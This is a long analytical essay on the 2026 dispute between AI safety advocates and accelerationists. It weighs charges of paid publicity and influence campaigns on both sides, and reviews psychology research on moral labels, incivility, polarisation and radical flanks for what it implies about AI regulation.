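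Zvi also argues against the marketing theory that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction. The research group Palisade published interviews about the risk with current and former lab employees, and most were with former ones. He attributes this mainly to cultural pressure and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread fear would presumably let its most frightened employees speak. This is decent but not conclusive evidence against the theory, because a company might want one carefully written essay from its chief executive and no unscripted remarks from anyone else.

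### Donors and publicity firms

Other critics focus on the organisations around the companies. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces links between effective altruism and a letter of 28 July 2026, in which about 1,300 laboratory employees asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. The article says that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and later worked for a philanthropic organisation in the movement. It connects the other leader, Steven Adler, to the movement partly through the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely place to plan a slowdown.

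A forum account opened eleven years ago is poor evidence that Hedley holds his views for money. It suggests that he was committed to the movement long before AI safety became a well-funded career. But donors can influence a debate without corrupting anybody, by paying people who already agree with them to speak full-time. The public then hears from those people more often than their numbers would justify.

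A shared source of money also affects how much weight listeners should give to multiple warnings. If ten speakers who gain from regulation each warn independently, the calculation above raises belief from 20% to about 94%, but only to 27% if nine of them are repeating the tenth. Organisations that share donors, staff and reading lists fall somewhere between these cases, so a map of their network is useful, as is a map of their opponents' network.

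Some financial ties are more worrying than others. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which offers grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at outlets such as the Guardian. Readers should know when an investor in an AI company helps pay for reporting on AI. But Wilcox doesn't identify any article that the money changed, which he would need to do to support a charge of corruption.

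Claims about funding can also go beyond the evidence. Ji (2026) had to correct the headline *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* because the sources said only that the campaign group ControlAI had "consulted" on the bill. Ji still suspects the group because its only publicly named funder led Anthropic's first big investment round. But the bill would ban superintelligence, and Anthropic is one of the few companies it would bind, so the suspicion makes sense only if a ban would make Anthropic richer.

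The publicity charge against Coxon became more serious on 24 September 2026, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY had been working with him. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. Coxon gave his "Not at all" answer on Fox News that same day, 9 September. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) adds that he later told the *Washington Post* no organisation had helped to promote his announcement before he posted it. He admitted asking about ten people in a group chat to spread it.

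Of the two denials, the one to the *Post* could be true, since the email dates from the day after his post. The one to Fox is harder to defend. His answer, "not at all", covered his whole campaign, and RedState reasonably objects that a firm was booking his interviews. Neither Coxon nor DEY responded to Pirate Wires, so he may have an explanation nobody has heard. If he did mislead Fox's viewers, they have a reason to doubt him on matters only he can vouch for, such as private conversations at Anthropic.

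They have much less reason to doubt his main claims. Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at Anthropic fear extinction, and the attack on Hugging Face happened whether or not Coxon had a publicist. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires report doesn't show that he made anything up. It also lists Timnit Gebru, who regards talk of extinction as a distraction, among DEY's past clients, so hiring the firm doesn't prove that a client belongs to one camp.

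### The charge against opponents of regulation

In a September 2026 analysis of posts on X, Tyler Johnston makes similar accusations against the other side. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and pick out dozens of accounts that were attacking safety advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine "lines of attack", which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, which tests AI models. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

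Johnston concludes that much of the activity came from accounts connected to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Andreessen's venture capital firm and the industry-funded Leading the Future. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who think talk of danger is industry hype. He accepts that well-funded groups also promote AI safety and that they deserve scepticism. He thinks the charge of running an influence campaign applies equally to the accusers and their targets.

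The posts are public, so other people can check what he found. But his method can't establish how much of the backlash came from industry. He selected accounts because they were pushing the message, which reveals little about everyone else who disliked Coxon's thread. A sudden rise in posts isn't proof of coordination either, because thousands of unconnected people would also react to the same news on the same day. To find out whether the accounts behaved unusually, he would have to compare them with accounts that supported Coxon, which must also have been busier that week. His nine categories are also broad. One is the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, a normal position in a policy debate.

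Johnston is an advocate who works for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, so his interpretation warrants the same caution as an industry lobbyist's analysis of safety groups. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) had already identified suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China, and near-identical wording is better evidence of coordination than timing is.

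The evidence of concealed payment is stronger. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz received an offer to promote messages for Build American AI, the non-profit sister of Leading the Future. Marketing agencies were offering influencers, for example, $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Johnston separately found that the group was paying a contractor that used fake AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future said that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge, and that it had ended the relationship.

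Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to oppose each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked safety advocates, while "Jonathan Doomer" posed as one. Both accounts started posting about AI on the same day. If the link is correct, this is worse than hiring a publicist to promote one's own views, because an invented extremist misleads people about what the other side believes.

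None of this refutes the claim that a pause would help China. The endorsement of an influencer who took $5,000 to repeat that claim gives no reason to believe it, but people can still check the argument against evidence about chips and Chinese models.

### Resignations, lost pay and old opinions

A sacrifice is usually better evidence of sincerity than a declaration, because a liar has less reason to make a sacrifice. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before he had earned the right to keep his shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, and a pause would probably make them less valuable. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

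Such resignations began well before September 2026. Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million, a small fraction of Coxon's audience. Publicity may help explain why so many more people read Coxon, but it can't explain why all three wrote something similar.

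How much a resignation proves depends on what the person gave up. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, so he kept a well-paid career in AI. Someone who leaves after a few months also gives up less than someone who abandons ten years' work. Resigning can also bring fame, which is a reward. Resignations are a biased sample too, because people who are content with their company's plans don't post about staying.

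An opinion is harder to dismiss as self-interested if the person held it before they could make money from it. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen says members of LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking, took very capable AI seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did. Greg Brockman reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe, before he helped found OpenAI. People who worried about AI in those years can't have started because of 2026 salaries, though salaries may have kept some of them from reconsidering.

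Critics of the safety camp have made sacrifices as well. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. The commentators in Johnston's sample who have no industry ties apparently aren't paid to attack safety advocates. Many accelerationists believed that technology improves lives before they owned any AI shares, and some bought the shares because of that belief.

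A person can be sincere and still be wrong, like the fanatic in the calculation. A sacrifice adds the most credibility to testimony about things a person has seen, such as how colleagues talk about risk. It adds less to a prediction. O'Callahan's resignation shows that he thinks AI is moving too fast, but it doesn't show that he is right.

### Accusations of lying among safety advocates

Some of the harshest charges of dishonesty come from within the safety camp. In late 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author named Gabe posted one such charge on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that many safety advocates privately thought all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but said otherwise in public to seem reasonable and keep their influence. Many of these advocates praised responsible scaling policies, which are company promises to add safeguards as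 models become more capable. Leahy and Gabe called this concealment "lying for personal gain" because, in their view, hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie.

The most popular reply objected to the definition. Most people would call such silence misleading at worst, and supporting a second-best policy isn't necessarily misleading at all. A campaigner who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly ask for $15 if that is the most voters will accept, as long as she doesn't deny wanting more. Another commenter wondered whether the silent majority simply disagreed with Leahy and Gabe, and worried that people would mistake "genuine disagreement" for "secret dishonesty".

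Leahy and Gabe said that anyone who wanted a stop could prove them wrong by saying so publicly, which was a fair test. They had singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop scaling policies, as "the loudest silence". A commenter noted that Christiano had posted his views on the same forum that day. He thought an enforced global pause could greatly reduce the risk if the world agreed to one, but he still supported scaling policies. He had therefore publicly stated much the same belief that they accused people of hiding.

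Silence is harder to defend when somebody asks a direct question. One commenter recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman testified under oath. A senator quoted his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then turned to its effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators he didn't think unemployment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. The commenter called this a lie of omission. The senator's turn to jobs partly excuses Altman's first answer, but not his second.

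## What do moral labels do to the people who hear them?

Whether or not Leahy and Gabe's charge of lying was fair, such an accusation can change how listeners think and argue. Researchers have tested several of these effects in experiments, but most of the evidence comes from American party politics, and few of the experiments used words like "murderer" or "shill". Applying the results to a debate about a pause therefore involves some guesswork.

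### Moral conviction and compromise

The psychologist Linda Skitka studies moral conviction, the feeling that a position is a matter of basic right and wrong. This differs from caring a lot, since a football fan can care intensely about winning without thinking that the other team's supporters are immoral. In 2005 Skitka and two colleagues published four studies that separated moral conviction from other kinds of strong opinion. People who felt more moral conviction about an issue wanted to keep further away from anyone who disagreed with them, even the owner of a shop they used. In groups whose members disagreed, stronger moral conviction was also associated with less goodwill and more trouble devising a procedure to settle the matter. That is a bad sign for AI policy, because much of the proposed legislation consists of procedures such as testing and auditing.

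In *No Compromise*, Ryan (2017) found a similar stubbornness among voters. In three studies, people who saw an issue in more moral terms were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them and give up material gains. This happened even on economic issues.

Skitka and Ryan mainly measured convictions that people already had, so their work doesn't show whether a speaker can create one. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* tested this in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Participants read messages about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms, topics close to AI policy. Some messages gave moral reasons to oppose the technology, some gave practical reasons, and others served as a control. Both kinds of reasons turned people against the technology. But the moral reasons also made people see the issue in more moral terms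 and become less willing to compromise, while the practical reasons made them see it in less moral terms.

Suppose one resident campaigns for speed bumps by saying that the council is gambling with children's lives, and another says that a bump costs less than repairing the cars that crash there. Both might win votes, but if the experiments are a good guide, the first resident's supporters would find it harder than the second's to accept one bump when they had asked for two.

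The messages in those experiments condemned a technology, not the people who make it. A label like "murderer" condemns people and seems likely to have a stronger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

Moral conviction also benefits a campaign, because people who see an issue in moral terms are more politically active. Safety advocates who believe that only a complete ban would prevent extinction may also want supporters who refuse to settle. But supporters who punish every concession are a serious obstacle to getting a pacing law through Congress, because it would need votes from members who would prefer no law at all.

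### Love on one side, hatred on the other

People tend to explain their own side's part in a conflict by love for their group, and the other side's part by hatred. Accusations of bad faith draw on this habit, which *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) documented in five studies. In the first, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated the motives of either their own party or the opposing one. The next two asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why people on each side supported attacks across the Gaza border.

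| Who gave the rating | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (scale of 1 to 7) | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Democrats and Republicans | Opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (scale of 1 to 4) | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (scale of 1 to 4) | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

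The pattern is much the same in an argument between parties as in a war, except that Palestinians attributed nearly as much hatred as love to their own side.

In a fourth study, of 498 Israelis, those who attributed more hatred and less love to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was only −0.23, so the bias accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who have already decided against negotiating may look for hatred to justify their decision.

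The fifth study tested whether money could reduce the bias. It divided 331 Democrats and Republicans into two groups and offered one a $12 bonus for accurately judging the other party's motives. People in the group without the bonus rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 out of 7 and its love at 3.89. People in the bonus group rated love higher than hatred, at 4.70 and 4.35. They were also slightly more optimistic about reaching agreements and less inclined to think that opponents could never change, but they were not reliably more willing to negotiate.

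That is a large effect for a chance at $12, but the participants knew that the researchers would compare their answers with what members of the other party said about themselves. A cynical participant could win the bonus by predicting a flattering self-description without believing it. Still, the rise in optimism suggests that some participants did change their minds. The sample was also mostly young and male, and only about a fifth were Republican.

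Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the bias again in two samples, each of more than 600 Democrats and Republicans, and it was about as large as in the original study. People who felt more threatened by the other party attributed worse motives to their opponents, but they didn't rate their own side any better. Hughes and Stewart did not preregister their studies (publicly commit to a plan of analysis before collecting data), and they did not retest the bonus. Their finding about threat is a correlation, but it is worrying for the AI debate, because some people on each side think the other side's policy could kill them or someone they love.

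Sometimes the other side does act out of hatred. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports games in which football fans and supporters of political parties could spend money to help their own group or harm another. It concludes that hatred can be an important motive, depending on how hostile the groups are, what form the harm takes and whether the conflict concerns morality. So an accusation of malice may be correct even though people make such accusations too readily.

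People are suspicious even of those they have no quarrel with. In an experiment with 323 people, *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* found that participants expected characters in short stories to behave worse than they themselves would have wanted to in the same situation. But Dolan (2022), in *Democrats and Republicans see each other as "more stupid than evil"*, describes research in which supporters of each US party disparaged the other's intelligence more than its morality. If the same is true in AI debates, "doomer" is closer than "murderer" to what most people think of the other camp.

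### Do moral words spread further?

A label can only affect people who see it, and a social media post reaches more people when users share it. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would get 73% more retweets than one with none.

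Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result from the original data and then tried the method on six other collections of tweets, on topics such as COVID-19 and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words in five of the six. This shows how easily a very large set of tweets can produce a meaningless correlation, especially when researchers have to choose which other factors to adjust for and how to handle the few tweets that go viral.

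The dispute continued with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), which reported a preregistered replication and a pooled analysis of the available studies. The replication found a 15% increase in shares per moral-emotional word, and the pooled analysis found a 12% increase, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. At 12% per word, three such words would increase shares by about 40%. Two of the paper's four authors had worked on the 2017 study, so confirmation from an unconnected team would be welcome.

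Preregistration keeps researchers from picking whichever analysis suits them. It doesn't prove that the words cause people to share the tweets, because angry tweets may differ from calm ones in other ways, such as how newsworthy their subject is. The effect also seems to depend on the setting. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* examined Chinese social media and found that the effect holds only under some conditions and can reverse.

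Counting moral-emotional words causes a particular problem in debates about AI. Burton and colleagues give "kill" as an example of such a word, so a post saying that AI could kill everyone would count as moral-emotional, even though it is a prediction and condemns nobody. If such posts spread widely, that wouldn't show that insults do. Sharing also doesn't show agreement, since people often share a post to ridicule it.

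### What rudeness does to trust and to the speaker

Moral labels often come with rudeness, though a person can call an opponent a murderer in a calm voice. In 2005 the political scientist Diana Mutz and her colleague Byron Reeves published experiments in which actors played two candidates for Congress in a television debate. The actors made the same arguments in two versions, but in one they were polite and in the other they interrupted, raised their voices and rolled their eyes. Viewers of the rude version trusted politicians and the political system less afterwards than viewers of the polite one. In a later study, Mutz found that rudeness filmed in close-up made people regard views they disagreed with as less legitimate.

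This matters for AI because most proposals to limit it depend on the public trusting a regulator, an outside evaluator or a company. A hostile argument that leaves the audience distrusting all officials is therefore worse for a safety advocate who wants a new federal agency than for an opponent of regulation.

Rudeness can also harm the person who uses it. In 2018 Skitka and the psychologist Jeremy Frimer found that politicians' incivility lowered their approval even among their own supporters, contrary to the popular theory that politicians please their supporters by insulting opponents.

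Frimer and other colleagues later analysed 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress and found that incivility rose by 23% in a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and politicians who got this reward tended to become more uncivil afterwards. Rudeness could still be unpopular with the wider public if the people who like and share political posts are an unusual part of it. A venture capitalist or campaigner who posts an insult about AI sees the likes straight away, but not the readers who think less of them and don't say so.

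### Opponents who seem more extreme than they are

False polarisation means overestimating how extreme and hostile the other side is. The psychologists Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara studied one form of it in 2020, in seven experiments and a survey with 4,282 participants. They asked people how negatively the other side would view something their own side had done, and the guesses were consistently too negative. Among Americans thinking about party politics, those whose guesses were furthest off were also more likely to believe that the other party was being deliberately obstructive. When Lees and Cikara told participants how wrong they were, this suspicion declined, especially among those who had been most mistaken. Another team later found the same overly negative guesses in 26 countries.

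Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how many of their opponents approve of obvious wrongs such as embezzlement and child pornography.

Moral labels could lead people on both sides to misjudge what their opponents believe. Someone who hears that safety advocates belong to a cult may assume they all want a permanent worldwide ban, though many want only a pause or stricter tests. Someone who knows accelerationists mainly from the phrase "a form of murder" may assume they all regard supporters of a pause as killers. Fake accounts such as "Jonathan Doomer" would make these errors worse.

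A well-known proposal for moderating extreme opinions is to ask people to explain step by step how a policy would work. In a 2013 study, people who did this reportedly became more moderate once they noticed how little they knew. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, tried to replicate this result in three preregistered studies and failed each time. Asking an opponent to explain exactly how a pause would be enforced may still be informative, but it probably won't make the opponent more moderate.

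### Twenty-five attempts to reduce hostility

Researchers usually test one treatment for partisan animosity at a time, with different questions and different samples, which makes the results hard to compare. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, published in 2024 by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and dozens of colleagues, tested all 25 in a single experiment. The researchers chose the treatments from 252 ideas that academics and campaigners had submitted. They randomly assigned each of 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or to a control group. The main outcomes were dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices (such as refusing to accept a lost election) and support for violence against the other party's supporters, each measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

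Dislike was the easiest to change. It averaged 68 in the control group, and 23 of the 25 treatments lowered it, by 5 points on average. That would undo about eight years of the increase surveys have recorded since the 1970s. The effect also appeared when money was at stake. With 50 cents to divide, people in the control group gave 17.6 cents to a stranger from the other party, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents on average.

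The most effective treatment, a video of British people getting on well with someone they disagreed with, lowered dislike by 10.5 points. A text arguing that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of political conflict lowered it by 10.2 points. Pointing out how much the parties agree on policy lowered it by only about 3 points. Assuring people that their own party was dominating American politics didn't reliably lower dislike, and neither did telling them that violent protest doesn't work.

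The other outcomes were much harder to improve. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for violence. The table lists four treatments that had clear effects on both.

| What participants saw | Change in support for undemocratic practices | Change in support for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey results showing that few supporters of the other party favour undemocratic actions | −5.8 | −1.6 |
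| A video about democracies that collapsed, with scenes from the 2021 Capitol riot | −4.7 | +2.3 |
| A video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side is less extreme than they expected | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| An advertisement in which rival candidates for governor promised to accept the election result | −2.2 | −2.0 |

Two of the four treatments corrected false beliefs about the other side, which is good evidence that false polarisation does harm. But correction didn't always help. Another treatment told people that the other party's supporters would not accept disasters, such as many more COVID-19 deaths, to win an election. It lowered dislike but slightly raised support for undemocratic practices. The "exhausted majority" text had the same mixed result, and so did asking people to write about someone they liked in the other party. The video about collapsed democracies increased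 support for violence, mainly among very conservative Republicans. Warnings about catastrophe can evidently affect listeners differently, which matters for anyone campaigning about extinction.

Voelkel and colleagues also compared each treatment's effects on different outcomes. Experts on polarisation had predicted a correlation of about 0.5 between reductions in dislike and reductions in support for violence, but the actual figure was −0.02. Reducing dislike therefore doesn't seem to be a dependable way to reduce support for violence. Treatments that reduced dislike more did tend to bring larger reductions in opposition to the parties working together (a correlation of 0.60) and in biased judgements of political facts (0.45). These benefits may be more useful in a debate about AI.

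The effects faded quickly. Two weeks later, the researchers followed up on ten of the treatments that had lowered dislike, and six still had an effect. On average, about a third of the original effect on dislike remained, but only 7% of the effect on support for undemocratic practices. Voelkel and colleagues think lasting change would take repeated exposure, for example through what politicians say or what social media platforms promote. A well-designed evening of discussion between accelerationists and safety advocates might therefore do good that mostly fades within a month, particularly if the participants go back to using X.

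### Arguing from the listener's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the listener's moral values instead of one's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known experiments on it in 2015. Conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are patriotic citizens who contribute to the country. Liberals became more supportive of military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities overcome disadvantage. Few people argue this way without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values, and conservatives given a similar task did no better.

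Supporters of a pause could try this with conservatives by talking about duties to children, or about the arrogance of a few companies that want to remake human life. They might argue to an accelerationist that one terrible accident could turn the public against AI for decades, as accidents did with nuclear power. An accelerationist talking to a safety advocate could make Andreessen's basic argument without the word "murder", by stressing the patients who would die waiting for a cure.

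Reframing has two drawbacks. First, a reframed argument is still a moral one. In the experiments on surveillance and hiring algorithms, moral arguments persuaded people but also made them less willing to compromise, so reframing might produce allies who refuse to bargain. Practical arguments about cost or reliability avoid this. Second, speakers who appeal to a value they don't share may look insincere. If a secular campaigner starts quoting the Bible to Republican senators, opponents can easily, and perhaps fairly, accuse the campaigner of bad faith.

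### What carries over to AI policy?

Research on AI policy has mostly studied things other than moral labels. Hoes and Gilardi varied whether people read about extinction or about present harms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to rate packages of rules whose features it varied at random. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey of 1,099 Americans, not an experiment, to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI down. None of these studies tested what happens when a speaker insults the other side. A fairly simple experiment could do so by showing people the same argument for or against a pause, with or without a label such as "murderer" or "cult", and then measuring what they think of the policy, the speaker and the other side.

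Until someone does this, the results on moral conviction are probably the safest to apply, because one set of experiments used algorithms as the issue. The results on party hostility are riskier to apply, because most American voters have supported one party for years and hardly any belong to an AI camp. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that political ideology did not predict whether people supported regulating AI at all. However, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulation than Democrats in 2022 and 2023, though the two groups differed less in their views of AI's effects.

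An insult aimed at "doomers" or "decels" may have little effect on ordinary voters, because it targets somebody else. It could also teach them that there are two teams and that one is contemptible. By contrast, the several hundred researchers, executives and campaigners who argue about AI for a living are the targets of these labels, and many have built careers on their views. We can learn little about them from short experiments with online volunteers. The surveys of Israelis and Palestinians are more relevant in one respect, because they found the same bias about motives among people in a real and bitter conflict.

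To correct false beliefs about the other camp, researchers would first need to know what its members think. Voelkel and colleagues could tell Democrats the truth about Republicans because pollsters had asked thousands of Republicans. For a similar correction in the AI debate, researchers would need to survey both camps, asking, for example, how many safety advocates want a permanent ban and how many accelerationists would accept AI systems replacing humanity. If a fair number of accelerationists said they would, an honest correction would confirm some of their opponents' fears.

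## Does hostile argument help or block AI policy?

An insult can make listeners less willing to compromise and still help a law pass, if it draws the attention of legislators who would otherwise ignore the subject. People who study or practise politics disagree about which effect is stronger. Some think hostility makes people misjudge a danger and turns it into a partisan issue, which stops bills from passing. Others think conflict attracts attention and makes an industry disreputable, which pushes companies and politicians to act when polite advice has failed.

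### How hostility could block a law

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and David Krueger, contains an early version of the first theory. They list "discourse impairment" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. When it occurs, people fail to assess and address the danger because they can't discuss it properly. This could happen if campaigners raise so many unreasonable alarms that people stop listening, or if opinions become tied to political ideologies, as they have on climate change. Researchers might also keep information to themselves because sharing it seems dangerous, or the subject might sound too much like science fiction to take seriously.

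Critch and Krueger add that bad discussion harms individuals as well as institutions, because people improve their judgement by talking to others. They also cite a study arguing that climate scientists may understate risk to avoid seeming alarmist. An AI researcher who expects to be called a "doomer" might do the same, and the public would then hear lower estimates than researchers give each other.

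Critch and Krueger warn about something that might happen and offer no measurements from AI. Their warning is also about judgement, not legislation. A country can reason badly about a danger and still pass a law on it, though the law may be poor.

In her 2009 book *Beyond Ideology*, the political scientist Frances Lee studied how issues come to divide legislators, using about 8,600 US Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Many were on matters such as space exploration, where left and right had no obvious reason to disagree. About a third of those votes set most Democrats against most Republicans when the president had taken no position, and more than half did when he had taken one. Lee's explanation is that a president's success helps his party at the next election, which gives the other party a reason to oppose his proposals whatever it thinks of them.

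A division like this would block an AI law that Trump opposed. Overriding a veto takes 67 of the 100 senators (and two-thirds of the House), and the Democratic side had 47 in 2026. Even if all 47 voted to override, 20 Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

Lee's figures don't prove that the president's position causes the division, because presidents often take positions on issues the parties are already fighting over. She also didn't study insults. A president can divide Congress by politely endorsing a bill, so Trump's talk of traitors may have added little to the effect of his taking a side.

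### How stigma could slow an industry

*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, October 2023) compares safety advocates to people who oppose new housing. Opponents of housing rarely say they are against houses. They ask for houses that are affordable and attractive and don't destroy wildlife, demands that are hard to argue with but can still block construction. Clare thought that demanding companies prove their models safe would be more popular than demanding a pause.

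The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whose plea to stigmatise AI developers is discussed above, replied in a comment on Clare's post that new rules were not the real aim. He called policy and regulation "weak, slow, noisy, often ineffective ways to de-fang dangerous technologies". He supported the campaign group PauseAI mainly because it raised awareness and stigmatised the AI industry, which could deprive companies of funding, recruits and status. He wanted effective altruists to call the industry "evil", though he admitted that many PauseAI organisers might just want better regulation.

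Miller had already predicted, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, that a non-violent movement could delay AGI. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he defends ostracism as the way social primates have enforced cooperation for millions of years. In his theory, stigma could work without a law, because a company can ignore a critic more easily than it can replace engineers who are ashamed to tell their friends where they work.

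*Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed* offers some precedents, including nuclear power. It also cites research on sex differences and on the genetics of behaviour, where stigma is said to have deterred students and cut off government money. These parallels are weak, because nuclear power also suffered from accidents and rising costs, and it is easier to cut off funding for a field that relies on public grants than for companies with rich investors. Anthropic sold its shares successfully ten weeks after Coxon's resignation, so stigma clearly didn't keep investors away, though the company might have raised more without his accusations.

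Stigma could also leave companies with less careful employees, because those who care most about what critics think are likely to leave first. A commenter on Clare's post similarly worried that burdensome regulation might stop only the most responsible companies.

Miller's strategy could also make AI a partisan issue. He said he didn't want that, but a reader of *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* complained that he then described the issue in highly partisan terms. The reader argued that if conservatives attack AI as a left-wing project, people on the left may decide to support it. Another commenter, in *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, thought that a sustained backlash could slow or stop advanced AI "as long as it's bipartisan".

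Stigma therefore depends on AI staying out of party politics, as Critch and Krueger thought good discussion did. In 2026, AI was still mostly outside party politics. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, began by asking why AI had not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. In September, The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* grouped executives and politicians by what they wanted done about AI, and found that the divisions did not follow "familiar lines".

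### Do radicals help moderates?

Hostile campaigners might also help their cause indirectly, by making its moderates look reasonable in contrast. But if people blame the moderates too, support for them can fall. Both are examples of the radical flank effect, the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about an activist group whose tactics and demands varied, then about a moderate group that was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and poured animals' blood over delivery trucks. In the climate change experiment, it either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and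 threw stones at their employees' cars.

| What participants felt about the moderate group | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification (out of 100) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group (out of 100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

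Support for the moderates rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. The radicals lost much more. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

In the climate experiment, the first group demanded an end to fossil fuel use either within a year or over 15 years, and the difference had almost no effect on how people saw the moderate second group. This counts against a popular argument among safety advocates, that calling for a ban makes a pause look like a sensible middle position. One commenter under Clare's post cited Extinction Rebellion, whose demand for net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 supposedly brought the 2050 target into the mainstream. Simpson and colleagues measured public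 support, so extreme demands could still influence politicians in the way the commenter thought.

The experimental conditions also made a positive effect rather more likely, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and no opponent told them the groups were the same. In the AI debate, opponents constantly treat different groups as the same, for example by calling both Yudkowsky and Amodei "doomers", although the two want very different things.

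Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got less consistent results in two experiments reported in *The Radical Flank*. In the first, which had 485 participants and concerned a protest about university catering, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the second, which had 455 participants and concerned a campaign against fracking, it only reduced support for the radicals.

### What happened when Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway

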